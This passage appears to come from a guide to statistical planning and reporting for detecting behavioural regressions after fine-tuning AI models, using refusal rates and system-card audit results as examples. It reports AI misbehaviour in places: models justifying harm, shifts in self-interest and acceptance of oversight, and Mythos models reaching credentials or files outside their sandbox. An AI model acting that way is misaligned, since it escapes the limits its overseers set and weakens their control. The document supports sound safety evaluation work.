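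But the evidence for the willingness to justify harm is weaker than it looks. A description often combines several differences and can pass because one of them is easy to recognise. Pope and colleagues drew the general themes from the descriptions that passed, but did not test the themes separately. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on which model rates them. For the edited model, an average of 29 per set of prompts passed with Qwen3, 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano.

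The method is also much better at finding large changes than small ones. Pope and colleagues measure success with the AUC, the chance that the rating ranks a random answer from one model above a random answer from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. They calculate that with 400 ratings, a single real difference among 135 descriptions needs an AUC of about 0.60 to be significant. A rater that recognised a behaviour perfectly would reach 0.60 only if the behaviour were 20 percentage points more common in one model. Even with perfect recognition, a 3-point fall in refusal would give 0.515. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that removing Harry Potter left the model's stated values unchanged. A team should use this kind of search to find new metrics, then measure each one with far more questions.

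### Explore on some questions, confirm on others

A team can get most of the protection without e-values or an AI agent. Before anyone reads the answers, the team randomly divides its prompts into an exploration set and a confirmation set. It can use the exploration set freely, reading the answers, trying different scoring rules and following hunches. It then writes down the behaviours it wants to confirm and how it will score them, and tests each one once on the confirmation set. As with a retest of flagged metrics, the correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover the behaviours on that list.

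All variants of a template must go into the same set, either exploration or confirmation, because a paraphrase of an exploration prompt isn't new evidence. A confirmation set also no longer provides independent evidence once the team has used its results to adjust the model. Testing on new questions doesn't remove bias in the judge that scores the answers.

Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a team has 1,000 conversations and 100 possible behaviours, one of which has got worse by 3 points, with a flip rate of 9%. If the team lists all 100 behaviours in advance and tests them on all the conversations with a Bonferroni correction, it will detect the regression about 45% of the time. If it instead explores on 300 conversations and tests the five behaviours that looked worst on the other 700, it will detect the regression only about 33% of the time. A team that can write its list in advance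 should test the whole list on all the data. Splitting is for behaviours nobody thought to list, because a correction depends on the number of comparisons, and no one can count how many differences a reader might have noticed.

The measured decline usually shrinks on the confirmation set, because the team chose the behaviour partly for its bad luck. If none of 40 behaviours has changed and each has a standard error of 1.34 points, the largest apparent fall will average about 2.9 points. On new questions, the expected fall in that behaviour is zero. Real regressions shrink too. If the true changes are centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, and both they and the errors follow bell curves, then

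expected result on new questions = measured change × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

With τ at 1 point, a measured fall of 4 points will shrink on average to about 1.4 if there were 500 exploration questions, and to about 2.8 if there were 2,000. In Kaplan's work on deliberate regressions, a drop of about 18 points became about 12 on new questions. The result on the confirmation set is the better estimate, and the one to compare with the margin. A smaller fall there doesn't mean that the model has recovered or that the regression was imaginary.

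## Planning an evaluation of forty metrics

Confirmation needs questions that nobody has used yet, so a team has to decide how many to write before either model answers any. The following plan for the battery of 40 metrics makes these assumptions:

- Each metric is a pass rate on its own set of independent questions.
- The baseline and the fine-tuned model each answer every question once, on the same servers, and the same judge scores both.
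- On every metric, the two models get different scores on 15% of the questions. The flip rate in the refusal example was 9%, so this is a heavier fine-tune.
- The team wants to detect a fall of 3 points, which is also the largest fall it will tolerate.

The number of questions per metric is then

N = factor × 0.15 / 0.03²

where the factor depends on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Factor | Questions per metric | Answers per model, 40 metrics |
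|---|---|---|---|
| One uncorrected test, 80% power | 7.85 | 1,310 | 52,400 |
| Bonferroni over 40 tests, 80% power on each | 16.6 | 2,760 | 110,400 |
| Non-inferiority on all 40, 80% chance that an unchanged model passes | 17.8 | 2,970 | 118,800 |

(The sections "How small a change one metric can detect", "False alarms when dozens of metrics are tested" and "Showing that a model has not become worse" derive the three factors, in that order.)

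The non-inferiority rule needs the most questions, 2,970 per metric, so the team plans for that number. It is also enough for the Bonferroni test, which would detect a 3-point fall 84% of the time. The judge will have to score 237,600 answers in total from the two models.

If an assumption is wrong, the number of questions needed per metric usually goes up. If the questions come in groups of ten variants with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each metric needs about 5,640. If the judge recognises only 77% of failures, each needs about 5,010. If the model has really lost 1 point on every metric, a loss the team would accept, each needs about 6,680 to keep the same chance of passing.

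Scoring each answer on many metrics requires far fewer answers than collecting a separate set for each metric. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the judge score each transcript on nearly every metric, whatever the transcript's subject. But many transcripts provide little information about a given metric. For example, a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. All 2,970 questions in the plan have to be ones on which the behaviour could plausibly go wrong.

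### If the team is judging the recipe

The plan so far tests one fine-tuned model. Suppose the team also wants to know whether the training recipe lowers refusal, and earlier fine-tunes put the seed standard deviation at 1 point. As explained in "Variation between training runs", the seed variance adds to the evaluation variance. For a single uncorrected test with 1,310 questions and one training run,

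standard error = √(1.07² + 1²) = 1.46 points

and the minimum detectable effect grows from 3 points to 4.1. With a Bonferroni correction and 2,760 questions, it grows from 3 points to 5.1. An unlimited number of questions would only bring the corrected figure down to 4.1, because the seed variance would remain.

### Questions, answers or training runs

Suppose the team can double its evaluation budget. To compare the options, it needs to know how much of the 15% flip rate is answer noise, which it can estimate with a null test. If the baseline flips on 10% of questions between two runs, and the fine-tuned model is equally variable, answer noise accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points and question noise for the other 5.

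The table shows the minimum detectable effect in points, with a Bonferroni correction over 40 metrics. Every row after the first doubles the number of answers. The last row excludes the cost of training.

| Plan | Change in this model | Effect of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,970 questions, one answer each, one training run | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Twice as many questions | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Two answers to each question | 2.4 | 4.7 |
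| A second training run, tested on its own 2,970 questions | 2.9 | 3.5 |

To decide whether to release a model, the team should add more evaluation questions if it can, because a second training run would not improve the estimates for that model. To judge the training recipe, a second run is by far the best choice, because the seed standard deviation of 1 point is already larger than the evaluation's standard error of 0.7 points.

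The model from each training run can answer a different set of questions. Four runs with 1,485 questions each would lower the detectable recipe effect to 2.9 points, with no more answers than the other enlarged plans. The three extra runs may cost less than writing the questions if they are LoRA runs on a small model, but repeating the full post-training of a frontier model would cost far more.

More answers per question make sense when questions are expensive. Let w be the cost of writing and checking a question, and a the cost of getting and scoring one answer from each model. The number of answers per question that gives the most precision for the money is

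K = √[(answer noise / question noise) × (w / a)]

In the example, answer noise is twice question noise. If a question costs as much as eight pairs of answers, the best number of pairs per question, K, is √(2 × 8) = 4. The team could then match the precision of 2,970 questions with one pair each by using 1,485 questions with four pairs each, at two-thirds of the cost. But if the team will reuse the questions for ten releases, the cost of a question per release falls to a tenth, and one pair per question is best.

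Answer noise can dominate by much more than this. In Wang's comparison of two training runs from one checkpoint, the variance of answer noise was about 36 times that of question noise. At that ratio, six answers per question are worthwhile even if a question costs no more than one pair of answers. But repeated answers waste money when a regression is confined to a few kinds of request.

A team that runs out of questions can vary the wording of the prompt instead. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a strategy that only added questions stopped improving once it had used all 200 available.

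The team can also sample more answers to some questions than to others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, about the same as from doubling the number of outputs. These intervals are for a single model's score, so the gain for a paired difference could differ.

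*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a simpler method with two rounds. The first round runs each question a few times to see how much its results vary. The second divides the remaining budget among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations.

This can go wrong with pass-or-fail scores and a very short first round. Suppose the first round collects two answers per request. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time, it will refuse both times in 81% of cases, so the request will look perfectly stable and get no further answers. If the team includes the first round in the score, it could record an average refusal rate of up to 97% for such requests. It is safer to collect some answers to every question in the second round and score only those.

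### Dropping questions that never flip

Questions on which the two models agree don't affect McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree.

In a trial on MMLU-Pro, removing nearly half of the questions lost 11% to 14% of the flips. If the lost flips were no more one-sided than the rest, the removal raises the minimum detectable effect by only 6% to 8%. Dropping the same number of questions at random would raise it by 33%.

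Finding the stable questions took ten runs of the original model, or about 120,000 answers. Each later test needs about 5,200 fewer answers, so the method reduces the total only after 23 tests, or sooner if the team already has repeated runs from null tests. It therefore suits a developer comparing many compressed versions of one model.

The removed questions may be the ones on which a fine-tuned model regresses. If the model started complying with 89 of the 2,970 harmful requests, and the baseline had always refused those 89, that would be a 3-point regression, but the shortened test would show no change.

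A compromise is to keep a random half of the stable questions and count each of them twice. If 55% of the questions are stable and they account for 2 of the 15 percentage points of flips, this cuts the test to about 2,150 questions and raises the standard error by 6%. The 3-point regression would still show up as 3 points on average.

### A cheap screen, then fresh questions

Most metrics probably haven't changed much, so testing every metric on 2,970 questions is wasteful. If the aim is only to find regressions, the team could start with 1,000 questions per metric and flag any decline with a one-sided p-value below 10%. This would flag about four unchanged metrics by chance. The team would then test each flagged metric on about 2,250 new questions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number flagged.

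With one real regression of 3 points, this plan has 80% power and takes about 51,000 answers per model. Testing all 40 metrics once, with one-sided tests and a Bonferroni correction, would take 99,600.

Kaplan chose two of the three behaviours in the fine-tuning study in a similar way. A preliminary run tested seven behaviours with 47 basic questions. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, but the scores for self-interest and acceptance of oversight seemed to move much more. Kaplan wrote 30 new questions for each of these two behaviours and reported only the new results. The other five behaviours may also have changed, because the preliminary run could detect only large shifts.

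The 1,000-question screen has the same problem, because a metric that is not flagged has not necessarily passed a non-inferiority test. The screen flags only measured declines above 1.6 points, but at that size and with a margin of 3 points, a metric passes only if its measured decline is below 1 point.

A release rule based on non-inferiority therefore needs its own two-stage plan. The team could test every metric on 1,300 questions at the 2.5% level, then retest any that fail, using 2,570 new questions and the same level. If a model is worse by exactly the margin on some metric, the two tests together give it at most a 5% chance of passing that metric.

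An unchanged model would fail the first test on about eight of the 40 metrics, but it would still have at least an 80% chance of passing them all in the end. The expected number of answers per model falls from 118,800 to about 72,800. However, the team needs 3,870 questions ready for every metric unless it can write the second set on demand.

### Spending more on severe and noisy metrics

Equal numbers of questions are rarely the best choice. A metric with a 30% flip rate needs 5,940 questions for the same 3-point margin.

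Narrower margins require many more questions. If five severe behaviours have a margin of 1 point, each needs about 26,700 questions. The other 35 still need 2,970 each, so the total doubles to 237,600, and the five severe metrics account for more than half of it. Widening the margin to 5 points on 20 minor metrics reduces the total to about 200,000.

The team can reduce the total a little further by dividing the 20% risk of wrongly failing an unchanged model unequally among the metrics. In the version with 35 ordinary metrics, assigning 15 of the 20 percentage points to the five severe metrics cuts the total by about 8%. A harmful model is no more likely to pass, because every test keeps its 5% level.

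Some failures are too rare for these methods to help. Anthropic says its main internal discussion of blind spots in the Mythos 5.1 audit concerned behaviours so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. For such behaviours, targeted prompts are a better use of the budget than adding ordinary questions.

### The order of work

1. Run a null test. The baseline answers 200 questions per metric twice, through the same pipeline and on the same servers as the real comparison. If many more than two of the 40 intervals exclude zero, the team has to find out why before going further. The flips also show how much answer noise to expect.
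2. Estimate the flip rates in a pilot. The fine-tuned model answers the same 200 questions, or the team uses results from an earlier fine-tune.
3. Write down the margins, the families of tests, the corrections and the number of questions for each metric. The plan should also say what happens when a metric fails or the result is indeterminate.
4. Carry out the main run once, and keep every reply so that a better judge can score it later.
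5. Test the flagged or indeterminate metrics on the questions set aside for confirmation.

A pilot of 200 questions gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate. If 30 of them flip, the 95% interval for the rate is 10.7% to 20.6%, so the metric could need from 2,100 to 4,100 questions. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to budget comparisons of AI search agents, cites earlier evidence that such forecasts are sensitive to the pilot sample. Planning for a flip rate near the top of the interval is safer than planning for the middle.

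The team can reuse the pilot questions in the main run if it looks only at how many scores flipped, not at which model did better. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the true average score, the number of flips gives no information about their direction, so using it to choose the sample size doesn't increase false alarms in McNemar's test.

Kaplan also advises organisations that fine-tune on their own data to write questions on which the model doesn't start near 0 or 100%. Two of Kaplan's other precautions are training a second model without the questionable data and testing with reasoning both on and off. Each requires another set of answers, so the budget has to include both from the start.

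### What to report for each metric

To check a claim about a regression, a reader needs the following information for every metric, including those with no detected change. The right-hand column gives the values for the refusal example, which uses 500 requests and a margin of 3 points.

| Item | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Difference | 90% to 87%, a fall of 3.0 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | A fall of 5.6 points to a fall of 0.4 |
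| Flips | 30 refusals lost and 15 gained, on 500 requests |
| Minimum detectable effect | 3.8 points alone, 5.5 after correction |
| Training runs | One, so the result is for this model only |
| Correction | Bonferroni over 40 metrics: p = 0.036, not significant |
| Margin and verdict | 3 points: indeterminate |

An entry like this is hard to misread as "no regression". It should also state the judge, the system prompt and the reasoning setting. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of methods for training language models, shows that much of this is practical to report. It lists the spread between training seeds separately from the sampling intervals, and gives the counts behind each paired comparison with exact and Holm-corrected p-values.

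Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers part of the list. Its behavioural audit charts show 57 metrics, each with a definition and a 95% interval for every model's average score. The card also names the judge and describes known blind spots. But the charts don't give minimum detectable effects or intervals for the differences between models, and the audit's description mentions no correction for the number of metrics.

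An interval around the difference between two models is much better for judging a change than a separate interval for each model. If two separate intervals of equal width just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.006, so a reader who looks for overlap will dismiss many significant changes. Each model also faced the same list of about 2,100 scenarios, so Anthropic could compare the models scenario by scenario and probably get even narrower intervals. Many scenarios produced two sessions per model, and an analysis should treat those two sessions as one unit.

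In the card's results on single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73) and Claude Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time (± 0.16). The fall is 1.7 points, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.4 if these are 95% margins and the errors are independent. This is good evidence of a regression, and it means the rate of harmful responses rose by nearly half. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 1 point higher than Opus 5, so the entry for this metric has to include the setting.

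Nearly all the uncertainty in that comparison comes from Fable 5.1, so more answers from Opus 5 would hardly help. If the margins of error come from the simple formula for a pass rate, Opus 5 gave about 15 times as many answers as Fable 5.1.

The card's results on long conversations about suicide and self-harm are much less precise. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of them (± 14) and Claude Mythos 5 in 54% (± 14). The card describes the models' overall performance in this area as comparable. Under the same assumptions, the minimum detectable effect is about 28 points. The difference could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 26, so this test gives very little evidence about whether the model got worse.

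The next release had a similar result on a much larger test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be sampling noise. Mythos 5.2 did only 0.2 points better than Opus 5.5, and with one attempt per scenario, an unpaired 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.4 points better to 1.0 point worse.
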